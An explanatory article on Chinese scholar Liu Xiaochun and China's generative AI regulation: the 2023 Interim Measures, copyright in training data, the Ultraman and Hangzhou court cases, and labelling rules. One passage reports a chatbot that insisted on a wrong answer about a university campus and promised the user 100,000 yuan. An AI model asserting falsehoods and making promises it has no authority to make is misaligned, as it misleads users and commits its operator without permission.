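# Liu Xiaochun on China's generative AI rules and a national AI law

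## Liu Xiaochun and the 2023 rules on generative AI

Liu Xiaochun (刘晓春) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on internet and artificial intelligence law. Liu teaches at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and directs its Internet Law Research Center (互联网法治研究中心).

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video, mainly through ministry rules. The central one, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), has been in force since 15 August 2023. It sets out the duties of "providers", the people and organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures are the legal background to Liu's writing on AI, including a 2024 article on copyright and training data, the material a model learns from.

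### Liu's post and fields of work

Liu is an associate professor in the university's law school, according to the author note to Liu's *从限制到调控* (2025) ("From Restriction to Modulation"), an article on children and AI in the law journal *Caijing Faxue* (财经法学). The note doesn't list degrees or earlier posts. A banker of the same name, who writes on finance, is a different person.

The article's footnotes mention some of Liu's other work. Liu has written about livestream selling and the Advertising Law for *Administrative Law Review* (行政法学研究), and about user profiling for *Internet Law Review* (网络法律评论). Liu and the legal scholar Lin Wei have also written about protecting children online, in a report that Lin edited and in 中国党政干部论坛, a magazine for Party and government officials.

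The 2025 article shows how Liu approaches regulation. Chinese platforms run a "minor mode", a restricted version of an app for users under 18. The platform identifies the child, limits the account and gives parents some controls. The limits can be severe. Game companies may serve minors only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Liu complains that many children avoid the mode and use the apps as adults. Platforms then know too little about which users are children to offer them anything suitable, so they resort to blocking, which drives more children away from the mode.

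Liu thinks AI services could break this circle. A service that holds long one-to-one conversations gathers a lot of information about each user, so the platform could recognise a likely child and adjust what it shows without confining the child to a separate mode. Current law is an obstacle because it requires a guardian's consent before a platform can process a child's data. Liu proposes an exception for identifying and protecting children, with strict limits on any other use. Liu also thinks regulators should phase in their evaluations of platforms and leave room for error.

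The weak point is the technology, since Liu reports no test of how accurately a chat service can identify a child and concedes that smaller platforms may lack the means to build such tools. Still, Liu clearly prefers giving platforms more information to having them restrict everyone. Liu's article on livestream selling, also from 2025, makes a similar case for controlling risk through more and better information.

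### From the April draft to the July text

The Interim Measures went from public draft to final text in about three months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published the draft for comment on 11 April 2023, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the two versions. The draft's title did not yet contain the word "interim".

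According to the order at the head of the official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May, six weeks after the draft appeared. The order is dated 10 July, and the CAC released the text on 13 July.

The CAC had published the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final version. Mok (2023) lists them in English in *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Four were the ministries of public security (the police), education, industry and information technology, and science and technology. The other three were the CAC, the broadcasting regulator (the National Radio and Television Administration) and the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission).

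Officials explained their reasons in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of answers to reporters' questions. They cited Xi Jinping's instruction to value the development of general AI while guarding against its risks. They also cited problems that had come with the technology's rapid growth, including false information, harm to personal information rights, and bias. They presented the measures as a way to carry out statutes already in force. Article 3 calls for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a common phrase in Chinese regulation, with different treatment for different types and levels of service.

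### Who has to comply

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. Within that limit, Article 22 defines providers fairly broadly, including companies that supply a model through a programming interface for other firms to build products on. The Measures also apply to foreign companies. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it.

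The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The April draft had no such exemption, and its scope clause expressly mentioned research and development. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at Han Kun, credit the change to public comments. They expected it to lighten the burden on developers while they were building a model, and to reassure the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

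The exemption probably helps developers less than it first appears. Article 7 gives providers duties that cover pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's learning. On a natural reading, a company can train and test a model in-house without following the Interim Measures, but it becomes responsible for the training data once it opens the model to the public. Copyright and privacy statutes apply to the company throughout.

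### Duties on training data and content

Under Article 7, a provider must:

- use data and underlying models that come from lawful sources;
- not infringe intellectual property rights that others lawfully hold;
- obtain consent for the use of personal information, or have another ground in a law or administrative regulation; and
- take effective measures to improve the quality of training data, including its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

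A final item covers any other requirements of the data statutes and the regulators. Article 8 covers data labelling, in which people tag or grade examples for a model. The provider must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

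The rules forbid providers to infringe copyright, but they do not settle whether copying a protected work to train a model is infringement. Providers have to look elsewhere for the definition of infringement.

The content duties begin with Article 4, which requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination when choosing training data and running the service.

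Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. This is a heavy responsibility, since Chinese internet rules otherwise place it on the person who makes or posts the material and treat the hosting platform separately. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must act against that user, keep records and report that too.

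Two further duties depend on older rules. Providers must label generated images, video and similar content under the regulation on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters media, including deepfakes. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

Providers must remove unlawful output once they discover it, but discovering it is harder for a chatbot than for a video site. In the article on children, Liu writes that public posts can be reviewed before, during and after publication, whereas an AI service produces its answers instantly and in private, and concludes that control has to come mainly from technical design and testing beforehand. Liu does not discuss the Interim Measures there, but the argument suggests that the duties on training and assessment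 may matter more in practice than the duty to remove.

### How the final text softened the draft

Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, sets the two versions side by side, clause by clause. Three of the changes show the direction of the revision.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties where no statute provides one | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct. For refusal or serious cases, suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | The same first steps. For refusal or serious cases, suspension of the service, with no fine |
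| Quality of training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Bad output | For any content that breaches the measures, filter it and prevent the model from generating it again within three months, by further training or similar means | For unlawful content, act promptly to stop and remove it, correct the problem by further training or similar means, and report it. No fixed deadline |

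The change on data quality may be the most important of these for developers. A provider could hardly have met the draft's standard, because nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, but a careful company can meet a duty to take effective measures. The drafters made the same change to the rule on output, where the April text had required generated content to be "true and accurate".

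Removing the fine spares providers a fine only when they breach rules found solely in the Interim Measures. The draft fine applied only where no statute already set a penalty, and under the final text, regulators still look first to the penalties in existing statutes.

The wording on intellectual property also changed. The draft required that training data contain no infringing content, which would have made a provider responsible for every pirated page in a very large dataset. The final text prohibits the provider itself from infringing others' rights, which leaves more room to argue that a particular use of a work for training is lawful.

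The final text narrowed or dropped several other duties. The draft would have required a security assessment of every public service before launch, and would have required providers to guard all users against over-reliance, where the final text mentions only minors. The drafters also deleted a ban on profiling users from what they type and how they use the service. The ban allowed exceptions in other laws, and Liu's later proposal would have needed one, because a platform that works out from conversations which users are children is profiling them in this way.

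Cai, a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, considers the final duties more restrained and the text as a whole encouraging to the industry. That is a fair general description, but some edits made the rules stricter. The final text added a duty to report unlawful content to the authorities, a clause on foreign services, and a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information from users.

### A ministry's rule and a law

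The Interim Measures are ministry-level rules, not a law in the strict Chinese sense. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws, and ministries issue rules that rank lower still. A ministry can fill in the details of a law but cannot contradict it, and it has only limited power to create its own penalties.

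The text of the Interim Measures reflects this rank. Article 1 names four statutes as the basis for the Measures: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. Article 21 relies on those statutes for most penalties, and Article 23 leaves licence requirements for providers to laws and administrative regulations.

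People's Daily's *以法之力共护清朗网络家园* (2026), a survey of internet legislation, covers work at all three levels that year: a draft law against online abuse, a draft State Council regulation on children's use of the internet, and a series of ministry rules. The ministry rules include interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, which five departments issued jointly in April 2026. So three years after the Interim Measures, ministries were still responding to new kinds of AI product with separate rules.

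Some of this material is moving into a higher-ranking regulation. In TMTPost's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*, a notice from July 2026, the CAC asks for comments on a revision of the State Council's general regulation on internet information services. The 94-article draft has a new section on AI services that covers labelling and would forbid companies from forcing these services on users.

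The legislature has also amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Guangming Daily, 2026), Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the amendment gave the force of law to lessons previously scattered across ministry rules, including the Interim Measures. But the paragraph Zou quotes is very general. In it, the state promises to support research, build computing and data infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision. The paragraph does not list provider duties as the Interim Measures do.

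Under the amended law, a network operator that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially grave. This is a hundred times the maximum fine that the CAC proposed and then dropped in 2023.

The difference in rank also limits what ministries can do about copyright. The seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures could tell providers not to infringe, but they could not add an exception to the Copyright Law. Only the legislature can do that, and until it does, lawyers and courts must work out how the existing law applies to training data.

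## Training data, copyright and scraping

Liu argues that training a generative model does not use books, pictures and songs as works, so copyright owners have no right to stop it or charge for it. The argument appears in *生成式人工智能数据训练中的"非作品性使用"及其合法性证成* (2024), a sole-authored article on "non-work use" in the Shandong Law Society's journal *Legal Forum* (法学论坛). If the argument is right, a provider that trains on a copyrighted novel does not, by that act, breach the ban on infringing intellectual property in the Interim Measures.

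### How training runs into copyright

Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin describe how a model is trained in *從技術本位到利益平衡* (2025) ("From Technology to the Balance of Interests"). A developer copies digital works into a dataset, then sets up a model with random weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Training on the dataset adjusts the weights until they reflect patterns in how the works express things, and the finished model uses those weights to answer users' requests.

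Copyright gives authors control over the reproduction of their works, and a training dataset is a very large collection of reproductions. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a guide from Han Kun, think a developer that loads, analyses and stores works on its servers without permission very probably infringes the reproduction right.

The developer can copy without permission or payment if the copying is non-work use (非作品性使用) or fair use (合理使用). Non-work use falls outside the copyright owner's rights altogether, while fair use falls within them but is covered by an exception. A statutory licence (法定许可) is a compromise that lets the developer copy without permission but requires payment.

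Fair use is hard to rely on in China because Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the permitted uses. Li An (2023), in *机器学习的版权规则* ("Copyright Rules for Machine Learning"), finds that none of the twelve listed uses covers machine learning. Article 24's last item allows other uses only if a law or an administrative regulation provides for them. The State Council could therefore add an exception by regulation, without an amendment to the Copyright Law, but on Li An's reading a court could not create one by interpretation. Wu Handong, a copyright scholar at the same university as Li An, likewise concludes in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则* (2024) that current law gives training no exemption.

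### Liu's case for non-work use

One of the three grounds Liu gives in the article's abstract is that training is "non-specific", meaning that it is not aimed at any particular work. A copyright claim normally concerns an identifiable work and what somebody did with it, whereas the developer of a large language model wants the patterns in a vast number of texts, and any single novel matters little. This describes training on a broad sweep of the web quite well, but not tuning a model on one illustrator's pictures to imitate that illustrator, because there the developer chose the works for their author.

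Liu also calls training an intermediate use within a production process. The copies are material for making the model, and the public never reads them. Copyright history offers some support for treating such copies leniently. Li An recalls the 1996 negotiations over the WIPO Copyright Treaty, where the original proposal treated the temporary copies a computer makes when displaying a page as reproductions, but included a narrow exception for them. Denmark and Norway wanted the reproduction right not to cover those copies at all. So many countries objected to the proposal that the conference dropped it.

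But Li An's other historical example, the player piano, points the opposite way. Player pianos ran on punched paper rolls, and in 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the rolls did not infringe the composer's copyright, since nobody could read them as music. By 1910, though, the Berne Convention, the United States and Germany had given composers rights over mechanical reproduction, because people could hear the music the rolls produced. Most of these laws added a statutory licence, so that manufacturers could keep making rolls if they paid.

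A generative model looks more like the piano than the temporary copy. Its training copies usually stay on a server for a long time, as Li An points out, and the model produces text and pictures for people to read and look at. The copies' intermediate purpose is therefore a weaker reason for excluding them than it first seems.

Liu's remaining argument, a policy one, is that training strengthens generative AI, which Liu regards as a basic tool. Society may well want basic tools to be cheap to build, but a tool's importance does not by itself explain why developers should pay for chips and electricity but not for writing. Liu needs a further reason to think that authors can do without payment.

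Copyright exists partly to encourage people to create. Liu argues that generative AI has changed the structure of incentives for copyright owners but has not weakened the overall incentive, so the law need not extend copyright to training to make up for a loss. The abstract gives no figures for this. Even if the overall incentive holds steady, particular groups, such as commercial illustrators, could lose much of their income.

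*机器利用数据行为构成著作权合理使用的经济分析*, an economic analysis of machine learning and fair use, also defends free training, but it acknowledges more openly that free use may do real harm to part of authors' market. Its argument also rests on a forecast, which is that new products will bring authors other income and society will absorb much of the damage over time.

Liu argues that training should be free and compares two ways to achieve this. One is fair use, which Liu describes as "in first, then out" (先进后出) because the law first brings training within copyright and then exempts it. The other is to exclude training from copyright directly, which Liu thinks is better overall.

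Li An, who supports excluding a narrower group of uses from copyright, sees several advantages over relying on fair use. Fair use is vague, and a small company may not survive a long lawsuit about its meaning. Exclusion also treats the developer as having done nothing wrong, whereas fair use excuses a wrong. Courts would not have to stretch fair use to fit each new technology. In China, a use that falls outside copyright also does not need to be on Article 24's list.

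The drawback of excluding training from copyright entirely is that any conditions on it need another legal basis. With a fair use exception, a legislature can let authors opt out or require developers to disclose what they used.

### A novel in a training set

The table shows how the three approaches would apply to a developer that copies a published novel into its dataset without contacting the novelist. The column on non-work use follows from the general idea, and Liu has not endorsed each entry.

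| | Non-work use | Fair use | Statutory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The developer need not ask | The developer need not ask if the exception applies, though some proposals let the novelist opt out | The developer need not ask |
| Proof | The novelist must show that the developer used the novel as a work, and a copy in the dataset is not enough | The novelist shows the copying, and the developer must then justify it | The novelist, or a body collecting for authors, shows that the novel was in the dataset |
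| Payment | None | Usually none | The developer pays at a set rate |
| Passages reproduced later | A separate claim over the output | A separate claim, and evidence against the fair use defence | A separate claim, unless the licence also covers output |

The difference in proof arises because Chinese courts, according to Li An, ask whether the defendant's act falls within the copyright owner's rights before they ask whether fair use excuses it. Under non-work use, the novelist's case would fail on the first question, so the developer would not need to justify its use.

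Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, list the factors a Chinese court would consider in deciding whether the training was fair use. A novel is highly original, which favours the novelist, though this factor often carries less weight. Copying the whole book may still be acceptable if the amount was necessary and the model only "memorised" it in its parameters without passing it on. The court would also consider whether training served a new purpose and whether it damaged the market for the book.

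The novelist's main practical difficulty may be finding out that the book was in the dataset. The Interim Measures require providers to explain their data sources to inspectors, but that does not help a private claimant. Li An and Wu both want developers to disclose information about their training data. A statutory licence would hardly work without disclosure, because nobody would know whom to pay.

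If the model later reproduces whole pages of the novel, the novelist has a claim over the output, whether or not the training was lawful. In *生成式人工智能数据训练中的版权问题研究* (2024), Ruan Kaixin and Huang Xinyu also judge the training by the model's output. They treat training as fair use if the model usually produces non-infringing content, and as infringement if it usually produces infringing content. They would not make an operator pay damages for infringing output if it had taken precautions beforehand and corrected the problem afterwards.

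*AIGC大模型数据训练版权规制的终端转向* argues for regulating at the output end and putting the burden of proof on the provider. If a user infringes copyright with the model, the provider would be liable unless it could prove that it took care during training to prevent plagiarised output and stop repeated infringement. The novelist would therefore not have to investigate how the developer built its model.

Reproduced passages also create a problem for Liu's theory. If a model can recite a chapter of a novel, it has retained something of that novel, so it is hard to maintain that training pointed to no particular work. *数字化背景下作品非表达性使用的著作权法应对* (2024) by Yuan Shuai, published a few months after Liu's article, also places a class of uses outside copyright. Yuan addresses the problem by limiting this class to uses whose purpose is not reading or enjoyment and whose results do not reproduce the work's expression.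 Training a model that recites the novel would fall outside it. Yuan also proposes statutory wording, with an exception for computer software.

### How far the exclusion should reach

Li An used the term "non-work use" before Liu's article appeared, but applied it to far fewer cases. Li An's example is a facial recognition project that collected about 500,000 news photographs and extracted 44,773 faces to train its system. The developer wanted facts about faces, and the system produced no pictures. Li An would exempt this kind of learning because it neither takes expression from the works nor outputs any.

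Generative AI mostly falls into Li An's other categories. Training a model on the work of authors in general uses their expression, so Li An would apply copyright to it but allow it as fair use and let authors opt out. Training a model to imitate one author would require that author's permission. Scientific research would count as fair use.

Liu and Li An therefore disagree about whether learning how people write amounts to using what they wrote. Li An looks at the output, which for a chatbot is plainly expression. A defender of Liu could reply that copyright protects particular passages, not the general habits of written Chinese. That is a good defence of ordinary training on a huge dataset, but not of a developer who sets out to copy one author's style, a case that Li An's categories handle better.

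Most of the other proposals start from fair use. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) ("The Case for the Fair Use Route") criticizes "non-expressive use", a concept similar to Liu's category, as an all-or-nothing test. AI products vary and change quickly, so the article argues for a rule that courts can adjust to the facts. It compares China's Ultraman case with a US case about the legal database Westlaw, in which the court reached the opposite conclusion on fair use. The article concedes that fair use is uncertain under current Chinese law and calls for legislation or a judicial interpretation to settle it.

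Cao Xinming and Fan Ye are more specific in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究* (2024). They would use the last item of Article 24 to add a training exception to the Copyright Law's implementing regulations. The exception would still have to pass the "three-step test" from international copyright treaties, which requires that exceptions be confined to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal use of a work and not unreasonably harm the owner. Cao and Fan would rely on the last two conditions to keep the exception flexible. Li An doubts that all machine learning could pass the test, partly because the term covers so many activities and partly because a market in training licences is already forming through platforms' terms for their users.

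Zhang and Wang object to any rule that depends mainly on how training works. They argue that such rules rest on a wrong description of the technology and take no account of what the developer intends to do with the model. They would weigh the purpose of the finished product and the safeguards against infringing output. They are criticizing the technical argument for fair use, but the criticism also applies to Liu, whose points about particular works and intermediate use describe the training process and leave out the product.

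### Paying authors

The proposals for payment contradict Liu's claim that authors need no compensation. *生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025) argues for a statutory licence, created by a dedicated AI law, with set prices and a system for paying authors. The licence would let a developer use works without thousands of negotiations. It would also stop a company that controls many copyrights from shutting its rivals out of AI, though Liu's exclusion would prevent this equally well as far as copyright is concerned.

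The problem is how to distribute the money. Cao and Fan think a statutory licence would be expensive to run. *大模型数据训练的后端补偿机制* (2026) ("Downstream Compensation Mechanisms for LLM Data Training") makes the same point, and adds that payments for training data would often not reach the creators whom AI puts out of work. For example, an author whose old novels are in a dataset may be doing well, while a young illustrator with little published work loses commissions.

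The article proposes to collect the money later, from AI services themselves:

- in the near term, the bodies that manage authors' rights would agree a share of profits with the main AI providers and spend it on projects and training for affected creators;
- in the medium to long term, the state could introduce a special tax, with rates that depend on the type of service; and
- later still, a levy on hardware could reach companies that run models internally.

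This is the most serious challenge to Liu's view of incentives because it concerns who bears the loss. But it doesn't necessarily defeat the case for non-work use. A legislature could tax AI services whether or not copyright covers training, so it could accept Liu's exclusion and still pay the creators who are harmed. In the abstract, Liu argues only against using copyright for this purpose.

The articles on the fair use route, the statutory licence and downstream compensation all came after Liu's. None of their abstracts mentions Liu, so the articles are better read as rival positions than as direct replies.

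### What the courts have accepted

Chinese courts have so far given more support to fair use than to non-work use. The Chambers guide discusses three decided cases on generative AI platforms. The Guangzhou Internet Court did not rule on training because the platform in that case had used a third party's image generator. The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted data input and training as fair use and refused to order deletion of data related to the plaintiff's work. The third judgment, from the Jinshan District Court, is not public.

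One favourable ruling does not make training legally safe. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intellectual Property 2026* that China still has no clear general exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, and that developers should not assume training is exempt. A leading Chinese intellectual property scholar also argues that most AI training in the country fails the legal standard for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*.

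MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026) reports that the national copyright regulator has made rules on training data and generative AI a priority in its five-year plan, and that the country's highest court has left these issues unresolved. The drafters of any new rules could still adopt Liu's proposal, although a court has already taken the other approach.

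### Scraping and data held by platforms

Developers get much of their training data by scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of data from websites or apps. Liu has made no known statement on scraping or on platforms' rights in the data they hold. The argument for non-work use does not settle either question, because it concerns copyright and platforms can also sue on other grounds.

Apart from copyright, the main legal risk of scraping is an unfair competition claim. A platform may not own the copyright in its users' posts, but it has spent money attracting and organising them. Ye and colleagues say that large-scale scraping without permission may be unlawful if it substantially replaces the platform's service and disrupts competition, or if the scraper free-rides on the platform's data in bad faith. Feng, Deng and Xue (2026) explain in *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the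 Anti-Unfair Competition Act* that the 2025 revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law added a clause on data to Article 13. A developer could therefore defeat a novelist's copyright claim but still lose an unfair competition claim brought by the website from which it copied the novel.

In *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (2025), Li Mingxuan of Renmin University proposes extending the idea of fair use to claims over public web data. Li argues that a developer cannot realistically buy permission from everyone with an interest in the data, because there are too many of them and they cannot easily trace what happens to it. Li also argues that allowing training in these conditions would benefit society and generally not harm the data holders' market.

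In *论公开个人数据爬取行为的侵权责任* (2026), Shen Jianzhou, a law professor in Shanghai, separates the platform's interests from those of the people whose personal data is scraped. People have a right to move their data between services, and within that right their permission can justify scraping that takes business from the platform, but not scraping that interferes with its operation. A scraper that goes beyond reasonable handling of public personal information is presumed to be at fault. It cannot rebut this by showing that it obeyed the site's robots file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. Shen would let the scraper refuse to delete data if deletion cost too much, but it would still have to pay damages.

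### Copyright in AI-generated content

There is also no known comment by Liu on whether AI output can itself be copyrighted. The best-known Chinese case on this question is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), whose defendant is an unrelated person with the same surname.

The plaintiff used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic-style close-up of a young woman at dusk. According to the court's account in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model AI cases, the plaintiff chose a model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, and set the parameters. The plaintiff then posted the image on the social platform Xiaohongshu. A few days later, the defendant cropped out the plaintiff's watermark and used the image to illustrate an online article.

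The court held that copyright protected the picture because the plaintiff had put intellectual effort into it, from conception to final selection, and had made choices and adjustments that reflected personal taste. A demonstration for the court showed that changing individual prompts or parameters produced different pictures, which supported the view that the plaintiff's decisions shaped the result.

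The Changshu People's Court reached a similar result in 2025, according to SCL's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025). The plaintiff had used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the heart, and then refined it in Photoshop. The editing made the case somewhat easier than the one in Beijing, where the plaintiff had used prompts and settings.

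Cao Bo (2026) criticises the trend in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, arguing that copyright in AI output would distort the incentives to create and reduce the material that everyone can use freely. Cao Bo would protect only compilations in which a person has selected and arranged AI output, and would let others use them under a statutory licence. Cao Bo also wants compensation for the people whose work trained the models.

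## Duties of AI providers and the case for a national law

Liu has said little in public about the duties of AI providers outside copyright and child protection. No dated statement by Liu is known on the Interim Measures, a provider's liability for what its model produces, the deep synthesis and labelling rules, or a national AI law. The closest is the argument in the article on children that AI services have to be controlled mainly through design and testing beforehand. Courts, ministries and other scholars have been more active on all four subjects.

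### The Ultraman case in Guangzhou

China's first judgment on copyright infringement by AI output concerned Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. Shanghai Xinchuanghua, a company with rights to the character in China, sued the operator of a website that offered a chatbot and an image generator. According to Chambers, users could get pictures of the character by entering prompts that contained the word "Ultraman".

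The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator on 8 February 2024. It found that pictures closely copying Ultraman infringed the right of reproduction. Other pictures added features, such as long hair, but kept the original design recognisable, and the court found that these infringed the right of adaptation.

To decide whether the operator also owed damages, the court asked whether it had taken reasonable care. It found three failures:

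- the operator had no complaints channel through which a copyright owner could report infringing pictures;
- it did not warn users against infringing other people's rights with the service; and
- it did not label the pictures as AI-generated.

These duties come from the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis rules, which do not themselves give copyright owners a right to sue. The court used the duties to decide how much care a provider owes others. A provider that fails to follow a ministry rule may therefore face a private claim as well as action by the regulator.

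The court ordered the operator to take immediate technical measures to stop generating infringing pictures, and to pay 10,000 yuan for the plaintiff's losses and reasonable costs, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). The plaintiff had asked for 300,000 yuan. For a company of any size, the order to prevent further infringing pictures probably matters more than the money. The operator had already blocked some keywords, but related prompts still produced Ultraman. The court wanted filters that would stop normal use of Ultraman-related prompts from producing a substantially similar picture.

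The court's reasoning on the duty of care is open to criticism because a label would not have prevented the copying of Ultraman, although a complaints channel would have helped the plaintiff. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an article on the labelling duties, says it is difficult in law to connect a missing label with an infringement, and warns against giving labels too large a role in such disputes. Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, object that the court did not decide whether copyright could protect the generated pictures, which they think it had to settle first.

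The judgment has nonetheless attracted interest abroad. In *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, Wu Nan (2025) considers whether Japanese courts could reach a similar result under existing law, although Japan has no equivalent of the Interim Measures. Wu argues that it is reasonable to hold a provider responsible if it neglects its duty of care, and examines the disclaimers in large AI companies' terms of use.

### Two later cases in Hangzhou

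The Hangzhou Internet Court also heard an Ultraman case, but the platform there let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on model that adapts a general image model to a particular character or style. Some users trained LoRAs on Ultraman and shared them, so other users could generate the character too.

The Guangzhou operator had supplied the infringing pictures through its own service, whereas in the Hangzhou case users chose the Ultraman pictures and trained the add-ons. The court therefore held the platform liable for helping its users to infringe, rather than as a direct infringer. Ultraman is famous and the add-ons were easy to find on the site, so the platform should have known about them and acted. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the judgment at the end of 2024.

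This approach is close to the "safe harbour" rules for video sites and other hosts, which protect a host from liability for its users' uploads if it doesn't know of the infringement and acts promptly after receiving notice. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, would extend these rules to generative AI platforms by analogy. Xiong accepts that a model differs from a storage service, but argues that a platform is still a network service provider under existing law. If a prompt reliably produces the same infringing content, Xiong argues, the platform may have to change the model's parameters.

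The analogy suits the Hangzhou platform better than the Guangzhou one. A video site can remove the file a copyright owner complains about, but an image generator has no such file and can make the same picture again. Xiong's proposal on parameters deals with part of this problem, but retraining a model may be expensive, and a platform that rents its model from another company may be unable to retrain it.

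Hangzhou's other well-known case began in June 2025, when a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and it gave wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. It later admitted the mistake and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

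The court rejected the claim. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise, and the court did not treat the offer as the company's promise either. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company had done enough about the false information by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, who describes the courts' general approach as fault-based liability.

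Fault explains why the chatbot company won and the Guangzhou operator lost. An image service can be expected to block a famous character once it knows of the problem, but no developer can yet prevent every false answer. The chatbot company had also warned its users, while the Guangzhou operator had not. Such warnings are now common. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes an AI app that helps a user plan a trip and adds that its response "serves for reference only".

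In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu Wei, a legal scholar in Shanghai, argues that a provider at fault for harmful AI output should still owe only modest damages. The provider is usually careless, not malicious, and a private exchange between one user and a machine often reaches few people. Xu would not make the provider pay for harm caused when someone else spreads the output. If the output damages a person's reputation, the provider could send a correction to the users who saw it.

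Xu's argument for low damages is compatible with Liu's preference for testing before release. But an award of 10,000 yuan gives a large company little reason to spend more on testing, so the two positions together leave most of the prevention to regulators.

### Visible and embedded labels

China's labelling duties began with the deep synthesis rules. The CAC published a draft in January 2022, and the final version took effect on 10 January 2023, according to DigiChina's translation of the draft (2022). The rules require a prominent label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as a swapped face or a cloned voice, but they left the details open.

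The CAC and three other departments set out the details in March 2025 in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Measures and an accompanying mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish two kinds of label. A visible label (显式标识) is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An embedded label (隐式标识) is data in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and records the provider's name or code and a reference number.

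Responsibility for the labels is divided as follows.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| AI service provider | Add visible labels where the rules require them, and put embedded labels in the metadata of generated files |
| Platform that distributes content | Check files for embedded labels, add a notice for viewers, and give users a way to declare AI content |
| App store | Ask whether an app offers AI generation and check its labelling material before listing it |
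| User who posts content | Declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool |

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a flood and posts it on a video site. If the site finds an embedded label, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If there is no embedded label but the user declares that the video is AI-generated, the site tells viewers that it may be. If there is no label or declaration but the site detects other signs of AI, it tells viewers that the video is suspected to be AI-generated.

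People's Daily describes a blogger who used AI to invent a flood at a toll station and a blueberry farm to attract followers. Internet regulators ordered the platform to deal with the account, and the police penalised the blogger. Someone who invents a disaster for attention has an obvious reason to remove the label identifying it as AI-generated. The measures prohibit this, but a screenshot or a change of file format can also strip embedded data. The site then has to rely on its own detection of AI-generated content.

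A provider may omit the visible label if the user asks, as an advertising studio might. The provider must first make the user's own labelling duties clear in an agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months.

Official commentators present the labelling system as a strength. *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, an expert commentary on the news site Huanqiu, praises it for following content from the provider to the platform and then to the user. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, an engineer at the national computer emergency response centre describes the labelling measures as a Chinese contribution to international AI governance. Liu has no known commentary on the labelling rules.

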